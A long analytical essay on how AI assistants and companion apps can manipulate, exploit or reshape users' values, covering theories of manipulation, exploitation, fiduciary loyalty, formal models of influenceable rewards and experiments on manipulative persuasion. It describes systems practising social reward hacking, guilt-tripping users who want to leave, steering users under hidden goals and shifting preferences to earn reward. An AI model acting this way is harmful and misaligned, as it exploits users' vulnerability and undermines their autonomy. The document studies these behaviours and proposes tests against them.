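Dropping the intent requirement without replacing it would count innocent people as manipulators. Graff imagines Alice, who spends an evening looking at photos of her friends at parties and feels that her life is dull. Her friend Brandon, who doesn't know this, invites her to a concert, and she accepts in a bad frame of mind. Brandon has not manipulated her. In another version, a social media feed shows her the photos and then an ad for concert tickets, because its algorithm has learned that users like her click on such ads in that mood.

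Jessica Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff quotes, offer a condition that separates these cases without mentioning anyone's state of mind. A behaviour is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the influence in question. Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, but the feed shows the advertisement because of its effect. This condition is not sufficient, since a good tutor also repeats explanations because they work. Combined with the requirement that the influence degrades reasoning, the condition classifies the tutor, Brandon and the assistant correctly.

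Graff doubts that anyone can explain a neural network's outputs well enough to apply this condition, so he asks whether a company predictably puts its users' autonomy at risk when it could avoid doing so. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. The analogy depends on evidence that the risk exists, and Graff says his examples are mostly illustrative. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to be tested.

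A developer can often answer Pepp and colleagues' question without examining the network's internals. It can train two versions of the assistant, one with the reward for continued conversation and one without, and count how often each brings up a relative's failings when the user wants to leave. If only the rewarded version does so regularly, the reward explains the behaviour. A developer that could run this comparison and doesn't is negligent, regardless of its intentions.

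### Nudges that learn

A nudge, as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define it, steers people by changing how choices appear without forbidding any of them. One example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. Susser and colleagues do not object to nutrition labels, which are visible and help people think, but they find the cafeteria display plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness. Defenders of nudging reply that the cafeteria has to put some food at eye level.

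The need for defaults does not justify choosing one because it exploits a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a crowded subway car, where Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software tailors to each person and keeps updating with new data. A feed or assistant can find one person's particular weakness and adjust its approach after each attempt, whereas a cafeteria shelf is arranged the same way for everyone. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents describing an ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

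Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, thinks a nudge is difficult to object to if it has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. Hypernudges are hard to scrutinise because they differ from person to person and can change within days. An inspector would need records of what the system showed to different users, or a set of simulated users with different weaknesses to test it with.

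### Exploitation without deception

Suppose a companion app is labeled as software on every screen, costs 15 dollars a month and never lies. A widower talks to it for two hours most evenings. After a year he is as lonely as when he started, but he keeps paying because evenings without it are worse. The company knows from its own surveys that many customers are like him, and it continues to design the app to keep people talking longer in the evenings.

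Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and allows that the victim may consent and even benefit. In an English case from 1903, for example, a tug captain refused to throw a rope to two ships in danger until they promised him 1,000 pounds. They were better off paying than sinking, but the court reduced the sum to 200. Wertheimer considers a price fair if it is roughly what a competitive market would set, where no seller can profit from a buyer's special predicament. If similar apps also cost 15 dollars, the widower pays a fair price. If the company raises the price to 40 dollars because he can't take a year of shared memories elsewhere, it exploits him.

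This standard fails when all competitors profit from the same weakness. Sunstein describes research in which university students wanted perhaps 50 or 100 dollars to stay off social media for a month, but would pay to stay off it if everyone else in their group did too. He calls this a product trap, because people use the product only to avoid being left out. A person's willingness to pay for a product is therefore poor evidence that it does them good.

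Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that exploitation is an abuse of vulnerability. In his view, we have a special duty to protect people whose interests depend heavily on our actions, and we exploit them when we use an advantage that this duty forbids us to use. He thinks dependence is most open to abuse when power is unequal, the weaker party needs what the stronger supplies, no other source is available, and the stronger party can withhold it at will. If the widower has nobody else to talk to, his dependence on the company meets all four conditions. The company then wrongs him even at 15 dollars, because it uses his loneliness to keep him talking longer in the evenings when it knows that these evenings aren't helping him.

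Bakers also profit from need, as a defender of the company might point out, but their bread relieves hunger and their customers can buy elsewhere. A company that profits from loneliness should likewise be able to show that its product relieves loneliness, and should let people leave. Some companion apps may meet this standard. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji et al., 2026) cites research in which such apps gave isolated people meaningful support and, in some documented cases, eased students' suicidal thoughts.

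Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it is a form of domination. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013), he imagines someone who finds a person in a pit and offers to pull them out if they sign a sweatshop contract. The person is better off signing, but the rescuer has used power over them to enrich himself. The companion company also has power over the widower, because it can change his companion, raise the price or close the service without giving him a say. A discount would not change that, but letting him take his conversation history elsewhere would reduce the company's power over him. Vrousalis is mainly concerned with labour, so his theory applies less well to a paying customer, though it fits better if the company also trains its models on the widower's conversations.

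The three theories lead to different conclusions about the app at its original price, and Goodin's seems the most convincing. Nobody has deceived the widower, and comparing the price with the going rate for companion apps leaves out what the company does with its knowledge of his loneliness.

The exploiter here is the company, because it receives the subscription money and can change the product, even if none of its employees foresaw the harm. The model gains nothing, since a reward in training is only a number that developers use to adjust it. A company whose income rises with use may lose money by helping people to need it less. This helps to explain the company's conduct and is a reason to bind all competitors by the same rule, but it doesn't excuse the company for choosing to earn its income this way. When one company builds an app on another's model, both may be responsible, the app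 maker for its prices and instructions and the developer for the training.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers also deal with people who need them, confide in them and can't easily judge their advice. The law makes them fiduciaries, who must put their patients' or clients' interests before their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies holding people's personal data should have similar, though narrower, duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog focus on loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

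Loyalty does not rule out profit or disagreement, since a good lawyer charges fees and says when a case is weak. A loyal assistant could charge the person with the job problem and tell them that resigning looks rash. But it would be disloyal to steer them towards a recruitment site because the site pays a commission.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, which would conflict with a duty of loyalty to users wherever profits depend on capturing attention. Balkin answers that companies must obey the law before they pursue profit, so a legal duty to users would come first. Khan and Pozen also worry that a weak duty would make companies look trustworthy without changing their business models, and would draw support away from stronger measures. This objection is harder to answer, but a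 duty that names forbidden practices is less vulnerable to it than a general promise to be loyal.

A duty to serve the user's "best interests" could also become paternalistic. An assistant that decided what was best for the widower might start limiting his evening use. A narrower duty avoids this by requiring only that the company's interests not influence the advice. Testers can check this without knowing what is good for him. Loyalty also needs limits to protect other people. A lawyer may not help a client commit fraud, and an assistant should not help a user forge a complaint about their manager.

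The duty suits chat assistants better than the social networks and search engines that prompted the proposal. An assistant advises one person at a time, often using what that person has told it in confidence, much as a lawyer does. A social network has to balance the interests of posters, readers and advertisers.

### Situations instead of groups

Xu, Ji and colleagues argue that the two usual ways of protecting vulnerable users ignore how a person's vulnerability can change over time. Someone who is coping well in January may be desperate in March after a divorce or a lost job. Uniform restriction blocks certain topics for everyone or removes warmth from all replies. Group protection applies stricter rules to listed groups, such as minors and older adults.

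Xu, Ji and colleagues make three arguments against uniform restriction. First, it takes support away from isolated people who benefit from that support. Second, it targets the wording of single replies, but harm comes from the direction of the whole relationship, and cool replies that are always available can feed dependence as well as warm ones. Third, it drives people to less regulated systems, though they give no figures for this. The second argument is the most persuasive. One reply that casts doubt on a user's sister matters little, but a month of such replies could leave the user with nobody else to call.

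Xu, Ji and colleagues argue against relying on lists of vulnerable groups, using the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Several sets of rules apply, and following the strictest would pile restrictions on the person who most needs company. Someone who is on no list gets no protection. The paper still gives children a higher baseline of protection, because thousands of ordinary conversations may teach a child what relationships are like without any single one showing a warning sign.

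They propose protections for "vulnerability situations", in which an empathetic reply is more likely to cause serious harm because of a combination of the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, the pattern forming in the relationship, and product features such as memory. They distinguish five such situations, which can overlap.

| Situation | What is at stake | How a kind reply can do harm | What the system should do |
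|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Safety, in an emergency or a long illness | Comfort delays a call for help | In an emergency, interrupt and state the urgency; in a long illness, don't treat every conversation as a crisis |
| Emotional | Control over one's feelings | Mirroring and endless reassurance feed distress | Acknowledge the feeling before advising; limit reassurance |
| Cognitive | Sound beliefs | Agreement passes for confirmation | Put accuracy before agreement; separate feelings from facts |
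| Autonomy | Making one's own decisions | One option seems the caring choice, or decisions drift to the system | Keep alternatives visible; support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | Ties with other people | The system becomes the main outlet | Claim no exclusive closeness; don't penalise leaving |

To recognise these situations, a system has to infer a person's condition from what they write, as an advertiser looking for insecure teenagers would. Xu, Ji and colleagues propose four guardrails. The system should infer no more than the reply requires. For example, it can decline to confirm a persecutory belief without deciding whether the user has psychosis. It should also discard each assessment when the situation ends, let users dispute its assessments, and prefer mild, reversible measures.

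These guardrails work less well for the relational situation. Attachment grows over many conversations, so a system can detect it only by keeping a record of the user, and that record is hard to distinguish from the lasting label the guardrails forbid. Xu, Ji and colleagues also want the system to step in gently while users still feel that things are going well, which is open to Bye and Kuhlmann's objection to overruling people's accounts of their own experience. Xu, Ji and colleagues concede that their proposal requires more than current systems reliably deliver.

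Developers can avoid much of the difficulty of identifying vulnerable users by applying the requirements that are easy to meet to everyone. An assistant can stop claiming that nobody else understands the user without working out who is lonely. Detection then matters mainly in emergencies, when the danger is often clear from what the user says. For slower changes, the system could offer users a private record of how their use has changed and let them interpret it.

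### Requirements for a fair relation

Developers should not select replies, features or model versions because they increase time spent, messages sent or return visits. They may track these figures to plan server capacity, but should not use them in training or release decisions. Auditors can check this by reading the training objectives and release criteria. Since other signals may have the same effect, auditors should also run scripted conversations in which the user's task is finished and count how often the assistant opens a new topic. Excluding engagement figures from training and release decisions removes a main incentive for what researchers call social reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by changing the user.

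A system should put no emotional pressure on someone who wants to leave. Some companion apps have used such pressure when users say goodbye. To test for it, testers can script several hundred endings in which users say goodnight, mention plans with a friend or cancel a subscription. Raters who don't know which system they are judging then mark any reply that tries to make the user feel guilty, claims to be hurt, hints at something left unsaid or reminds the user that other people have let them down. The script should continue the next day, to check that the system doesn't turn cold towards someone who left. This sort of pressure is wrong in at least some of its forms under each of the four accounts of manipulation, so the requirement does not depend on which of them is right.

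A system must not change a user's commercial terms because they revealed a weakness. To check this, testers create pairs of simulated users who are identical except that one mentions a bereavement or a lost job, then compare the prices, advertisements, offers and reminders to return that each receives. Any difference that favours the company counts as a failure, but extra help in an emergency does not.

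A system should disclose commercial interests next to the advice they might affect. Disclosure keeps the influence from being hidden, but loyalty also requires that these interests not affect the advice. To test this, testers can describe two recruitment sites with the same features, tell the system that one pays a commission, and then swap the names. The commission should not change which site the system recommends.

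Leaving should be as easy as joining. Sunstein describes services that people can join with one click but leave only after repeated meetings at an inconvenient place, and he notes that Europe and North America have begun to act against this. Testers time both processes and count the steps. Data export, already among the requirements for cognitive agency, matters here too, because the widower's year of conversations lets the company raise his price.

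Finally, a company that sells a product to relieve a need should test whether the product works. The maker of a companion app, for example, should randomly assign volunteers to use the app or go without it for six months and measure loneliness in both groups with an established questionnaire. If the app makes no difference, the company should stop advertising it as a remedy for loneliness and stop encouraging lonely customers to use it more.

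## Formal argument: aligning a system with values that it can change

An assistant can treat its user fairly and still work towards the wrong goal. Value alignment means making a system act according to human values, and deciding whose values count and which ones. That decision is harder when someone uses an assistant for months, because the assistant can change the values it is supposed to serve.

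### What a system could align with

Suppose Nadia has a new job with clients in Madrid and wants to learn Spanish. Whenever she has an email to send, her AI assistant can teach, by helping her write it herself, or tell, by writing it for her. Both options are honest, and neither takes advantage of her. Which one serves her values depends on what the developer counts as her values.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an assistant could be aligned with. It could follow Nadia's instructions, but taking them too literally is dangerous, as King Midas found when he got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. It could follow her intentions, though people sometimes intend things that are misinformed or harmful. It could follow her revealed preferences, the ones her behaviour suggests. If she clicks "write it for me" on nine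 busy evenings out of ten, this target favours telling. It could follow her informed preferences, which are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. It could serve her interests, which are what is good for her, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not she wants it. Finally, it could act on values, which for Gabriel means doing what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that.

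Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences matter most here, because preference-based training relies on what people choose. Many sets of wants can explain the same behaviour. Nadia's nine clicks could mean that she has given up on Spanish or that she is tired. People also choose things that harm them, and they adapt to what they have. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to going without. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

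The other targets have problems too. Informed preferences correct Nadia's mistakes, but somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt others. People agree more widely about interests, but Nadia would have no right to steal even if it were in her interest. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that let people direct the system within limits that protect everyone. He leaves open which principles these should be and who should choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes counting a criterion that people use in making choices as a value only if they care about it for its own sake. Under this definition, being able to talk to people in their own language could be one of Nadia's values, but finishing an email by six could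 not, because it is only a means to something else.

### A user who changes

Developers usually try to find out people's values first and then build a system to match them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they fix the training signal when they collect people's judgements, so the finished model is trained towards the values people held then, while its users go on changing. The model may cause some of that change. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the shifts lasted at least two weeks.

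*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the mathematics of learning systems to formalize the problem of aligning a system with values that it can change. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has four parts: the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score.

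Carroll and colleagues add a term θ (theta) for everything about a person that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition rule becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), which gives the joint probability of the next state s and the next θ, given the current ones and the action a. An action can therefore change how the person judges the system's actions.

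Nadia's case needs only two values of θ. As a learner, she values a session of teaching at 3 and a session of telling at 2. One session of telling turns her into someone who wants quick answers. She then values telling at 5 and teaching at 1, and she does not change back. Suppose she uses the assistant for ten sessions.

- Scored by her values at the time, telling earns 2 + 9 × 5 = 47 and teaching earns 10 × 3 = 30.
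- Scored by her original values, telling earns 10 × 2 = 20 and teaching earns 30.

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every set of values the person could come to have. An assistant that scores itself by Nadia's values at the time will tell, and it earns its 47 points by making her easier to please. Recommenders come close to this when developers train them to maximise clicks over many sessions, since each click reflects what the user wants by then. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar process as "preference laundering", in which the system's objectives become the user's wishes and the system then appears to serve them.

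Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two possible sets of values and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average score per session can be higher after the change than it could ever be before, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For Nadia, the averages are 5 after the change and 3 before it. Planning two sessions ahead is enough, because telling scores 7 in total and teaching scores 6.

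A system that considered only one session at a time would teach her, because 3 is more than 2. But short-term planning also causes problems. Clickbait gets the most clicks now but loses the user's trust later, and YouTube explored longer-term planning partly to avoid it.

AI systems can also change people without being rewarded for it. Nora Ammann argues in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that companies profit from predictable customers, so an AI assistant might narrow someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. A commenter on the essay replies that most recommenders optimize only one step ahead, so any narrowing of tastes is usually a side effect. Designers can remove an incentive by changing the training objective, but they will find a side effect only by measuring what happens to users.

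### Why freezing the original values fails

Scoring everything by Nadia's original values favours teaching, which seems right, but the same numbers can describe a case where this method seems to give the wrong result. A man who is afraid of driving values a session spent planning bus routes at 3 and a session of driving practice at 2, but after one practice session he values practice at 5. By his original values, the assistant should plan bus routes for ever. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that people's verdict on a case can reverse when the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. The model alone is therefore not enough to tell which changes in values are good.

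They call this failure reward lock-in. In one of their examples, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves what Charlie wants at the start will encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it on newer feedback may not help, because by then Charlie may ask for the same encouragement.

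Serving someone's original values can also change the person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps him there even though he comes to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose values count. The table applies them to Nadia, assuming that she would have stayed a learner without the assistant and that teaching does not change her.

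| Values that score each session | Choice for Nadia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at that moment | Tell, 47 to 30 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | Tell, 50 to 30 | Excuses any influence that she later approves of |
| Hers at the start | Teach, 30 to 20 | Locks her in |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | Teach, 30 to 20 | Gives up on improvements that only the assistant could bring about |
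| Hers at that moment, but the assistant must leave their development unchanged | Teach | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Hers at that moment, one session at a time | Teach, 3 to 2 | Ignores slow harm, as with clickbait |
| A set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| All those she could come to have, each compared with doing nothing | Depends on what doing nothing is worth | May allow only doing nothing |

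Preference-based training resembles scoring a system by the values people hold at the end, because raters judge a reply after it has already influenced them, including through flattery.

Carroll and colleagues propose the comparison with doing nothing. A policy passes if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system, and if no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another. How much this protects Nadia depends on what she would do without the system. If doing nothing is worth zero to both versions of her, telling throughout passes. If she would otherwise take an evening class that the learner values at 2.5 a session, doing nothing is worth 25 by her original values, and telling throughout fails because it is worth only 20.

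In other cases, the rule blocks every option except doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would want only conspiracy videos once he was one. They suggest that such a result is a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

### Telling good changes from bad ones

A system can go wrong both by changing people and by keeping them as they are, so designers need to know which changes are legitimate. Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* proposes that systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about. If one person comes to love opera through a friend's enthusiasm and another through a cult's pressure, only the second has been wronged, even though both now love opera.

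Reflective endorsement is the most popular test. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from serving a commitment that is informed, reflectively endorsed and open to revision. The man who learns to drive passes this test if he is glad of it afterwards. But the influence can also produce the endorsement. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

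Another test is whether the person took an active part in the change. Ammann considers a change illegitimate if something seriously impedes a person's ability to determine its course and correct it. The man who asks for help with his fear is in charge of what happens, while Nadia only wanted an email written. This test rules out some changes that would be acceptable if endorsement were enough. Applied strictly, however, it would also rule out much of ordinary life, since people often come to care about things they never set out to care about. An assistant does nothing wrong if it mentions a Spanish novel and the person develops a lifelong interest as a result.

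Ammann's mention of correcting the course suggests another test, which is whether the person can reverse the change. This is easier to check than a state of mind. But some good changes, such as learning to read, are permanent, and being able to reverse a change is of little use to someone who no longer wants to. Nadia, for example, can press "teach" at any time but never does after the first session.

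Each test fails in different cases, so a designer should use all three and look more closely when they disagree. A change needs little justification if the user asked for it, can undo it and still approves of it, but much more if the user only approves of it afterwards. Evidence about what caused the change also helps. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences shift over time for different reasons, and argues that developers must understand the mechanism before deciding whether to follow a shift or filter it out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies real chats, has working criteria for identifying users who later say that the AI talked them into a moral position. Such statements are good evidence, but they cannot reveal users who never come to regret the change.

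The endorsement test also faces a regress. Nadia's approval counts only if the assistant did not produce it. She could reflect on how she came to approve, but the assistant may have shaped that reflection too, and the same doubt applies to any further reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model guides people through a dialogue about their values to help them specify how an AI agent should act. Its questions may well help people put into words what they care about, but they also determine which trade-offs people think about.

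The regress would be fatal if endorsement had to come from a mind that nothing had influenced. Nobody has such a mind, and people can still tell a good teacher from a cult. To judge an approval, they need to know whether it depends on the influence they suspect, and researchers can test that by varying the influence. Nadia could reflect with the assistant, with a friend, or alone after two weeks without it. If she approves only when the assistant asks the questions, her approval counts for little. This test will miss a change so deep that she approves of it in all three situations. To detect such a change, researchers have to compare users with similar people who never had the assistant.

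### When the relationship affects the score

So far Nadia's ratings have been honest reports of what she values, but attachment can distort them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, argues that a relationship with an AI system affects both what people want and how they judge what they get. After months of friendly sessions, Nadia might give a poor lesson five stars because she feels indebted to the assistant. The paper introduces the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

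According to Kirk and colleagues, an exchange feels like a relationship when each side's behaviour affects the other, neither could be replaced without a loss, and past conversations carry over into later ones. Memory and personalisation strengthen all three features. The argument depends on how the user perceives the relationship, so it does not require the software to feel anything.

In AI safety, reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as the use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn the system short-term rewards but undermine the user's long-term well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, personal disclosures or higher ratings. The methods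 include flattery and pressure not to leave, and Kirk and colleagues cite Replika companions that dissuaded users from deleting the app. They worry most about cases that neither the system nor the user intends, because people at least know to guard against deliberate fraud.

The paper then sets out three dilemmas, each of which concerns one basic psychological need.

- Competence, the experience of mastering something, sets the present self against the future self. Nadia wants the email sent tonight, and she also wants to speak Spanish next year.
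- Autonomy raises the question of where the person ends and the system begins. If the assistant has suggested most of Nadia's goals for a year, it is hard to say which are hers.
- Relatedness, the experience of belonging, sets the AI relationship against human ones. Practising with software that never gets impatient may prepare Nadia for her clients, or it may make real conversations seem too much trouble.

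These dilemmas show what to measure over months of use, though they don't settle what a designer should do. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of the research on human-computer interaction relies on single sessions, which are too short for any of these effects to develop.

### Roles and limits in place of preferences

Some of the trouble comes from making preferences the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot. Nadia gave teaching a 3 after weighing time against progress one evening, and she might weigh them differently on another. Raters' comparisons reveal even less about her, because raters usually judge something narrow, such as how well a reply follows its instructions. A model of such judgements can guide single replies but doesn't show what would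 be good for Nadia over a year.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a system with the standards of its social role, which everyone affected would negotiate. For a general assistant, the target is the ideal of a good assistant. This helps with changing values because the standard stays the same when the user's wants change. For example, a good language tutor does not start doing a pupil's homework because the pupil has begun to enjoy having it done.

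Nadia may want a secretary some days and a tutor on others, and the assistant can influence which she asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that a system that adds up its rewards across all the tasks it is given has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easier to satisfy. They suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a task but don't rank one series of tasks against another. If teaching and telling counted as separate tasks, such an assistant would try to do each well, and would never compare 47 with 30. This would remove the incentive to change Nadia, though she might still change as a side effect. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

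Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will influence preferences and try to set limits. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only under five constraints:

- Inner coherence: conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, added up over time, stays below a threshold.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person does not strongly prefer another course that was readily available.
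- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline, both at each step and in total.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences do not increase on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The constraints work better together than alone. Endorsement alone would let the assistant tell Nadia the answers instead of teaching her, because it depends on what she endorses in the tenth session. Bounded influence would prevent this, because her preference, measured as the value of telling minus the value of teaching, jumps from −1 to +4 in one session, while under a human tutor it might have stayed at −1. Inner coherence alone would let the assistant resolve the conflict between Nadia's wish for quick answers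 and her wish to speak Spanish by weakening the second wish, which bounded influence would also prevent.

Much therefore depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran argue that comparing a system with doing nothing is so cautious that it would often recommend inaction, and they suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They don't specify thresholds or how to measure preferences, so developers still have to settle both before they can use the constraints as requirements. Their suggestion that the demands should grow with a system's influence is sensible, because a unit converter needs none of these checks and a companion app with memory needs most of them.

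### Requirements for changing values

A developer should state whose values the system serves, and from what point in time. For a language assistant, these could be the goals that users set at the start and revise at regular reviews. Testers then run long conversations with simulated users and score them by the user's values at the start, during the conversation and at the end. If a new version scores higher than the old one only by values that it produced itself, as telling does for Nadia, the developer should not release it without evidence that users asked for the change.

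Simulated users change only in the ways their programmers expect, so the developer also needs a randomised trial with people, like the one for unaided judgement. Here the comparison group uses a suitable baseline, such as a human tutor or a version without memory, and both groups report every month how much various goals matter to them. The two groups' ratings of goals that they did not ask to work on must not diverge by more than a set margin. The trial would detect changes that the system causes as a side effect as well as those it has an incentive to cause.

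When a user's repeated choices conflict with a goal they have stated, the assistant must not replace that goal without asking. If Nadia picks "write it for me" five times in a row, the assistant can show her the goal in her own words and ask whether it still holds. Testers script simulated users who act against their stated goals, and check that the assistant asks once and accepts the answer. They also script users who announce a new goal, which the assistant must follow in the same session so that users are not held to the old one.

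The same approach suits people like Alice, who ask a system to refuse their future requests. The assistant can remind her of her earlier request and propose a short delay, but should then order the food. Refusing would give the earlier Alice complete authority over the later one, and ordering the food without comment would make the earlier request pointless.

Developers should not cite users' approval as evidence of alignment unless users still approve after time away from the system. To check this, an interviewer with no ties to the developer meets a random sample of users after two weeks without the assistant, shows them how their use and goals have changed, and asks whether they approve. Another random sample answers the same questions inside the app. If approval is much higher inside the app, the developer should discount the in-app answers.

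Users must also be able to switch back to being taught. Testers script a user who has been given answers for fifty sessions and now asks to be taught. Raters compare these lessons with those a new user receives, without knowing which user is which, and mark any reply that discourages the switch. The script should continue for another ten sessions, because an assistant that has stored months of requests for quick answers may teach well at first and then drift back to writing the emails.

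## Controlled experiments on influence: persuasion, flattery and attachment

The example of Nadia and her assistant relies on the assumption that a system can change what a person wants. Randomised experiments measure how much AI systems influence people. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a system, so the groups start out alike. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the system caused the difference.

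### Manipulative cues and how well they work

Suppose a chatbot warns a woman that her children will suffer if she picks the wrong pension fund. She ignores the warning and picks the fund she already had in mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) would call this a process harm, because the chatbot tried to bypass her reasoning, even though it failed. An outcome harm would occur if the attempt worked and she believed or did something bad for her as a result.

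The researchers, from Google DeepMind, measured process and outcome separately in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the public policy studies, participants considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies they chose between two food supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. The researchers invented the funds and supplements. Chance decided how each person learned more about the choice:

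- **Control:** they turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side.
- **Unsteered:** they chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side, and instructions not to deceive them or invent information.
- **Steered:** they chatted with the same model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.

A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of the steered model's replies and in 8.8 per cent of the unsteered model's. The table shows how many people switched from the opposite side to the one that the cards or the model promoted.

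| Domain | Control | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, the steered model used cues more than three times as often as the unsteered one but did not change significantly more minds. In the finance studies, steering made no significant difference to how many people switched funds, but it made people more likely to strengthen a preference they already had. Steering made the model more persuasive in the health studies, where the unsteered model did no better than the cards. The health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other customers. Cues sometimes work, but the number a model uses is a poor predictor of how many people it will persuade.

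The influence extended to money in the finance studies, where 52 per cent of the people who read cards staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 60 per cent of those who talked to the unsteered model and 62 per cent of those who talked to the steered one. Neither version of the model significantly increased donations in the policy studies or purchases in the health studies.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed their minds less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. This doesn't prove that frightening people backfires, because the researchers didn't assign individual cues at random, and a model may resort to fear when a user is already resisting.

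A developer still has good reason to ban all eight cues, since it is wrong to frighten people with exaggerated dangers whether or not they give in. But the ban would have done little for the participants who switched funds, because nearly as many switched with the unsteered model. Both versions had a hidden goal, so a second rule should forbid a system from steering users, without telling them, towards a choice that someone else has picked for them. This extends the earlier requirement to disclose commercial interests. Testers can put such a goal in the system's instructions and check whether the system refuses or tells the user.

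No participant talked to a neutral chatbot, so the studies can't separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of conversation itself. The researchers also ran simulated conversations with a model whose only task was to help the user decide. That model used cues in 1.9 per cent of its replies, compared with 22.3 per cent for the unsteered model, so removing the goal seems to remove most of the cues.

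A ban also has to be enforceable, so it should concentrate on clear cases, such as an invented deadline. The model used to detect cues agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set that the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Testing also needs to cover every country where the product is sold, because results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

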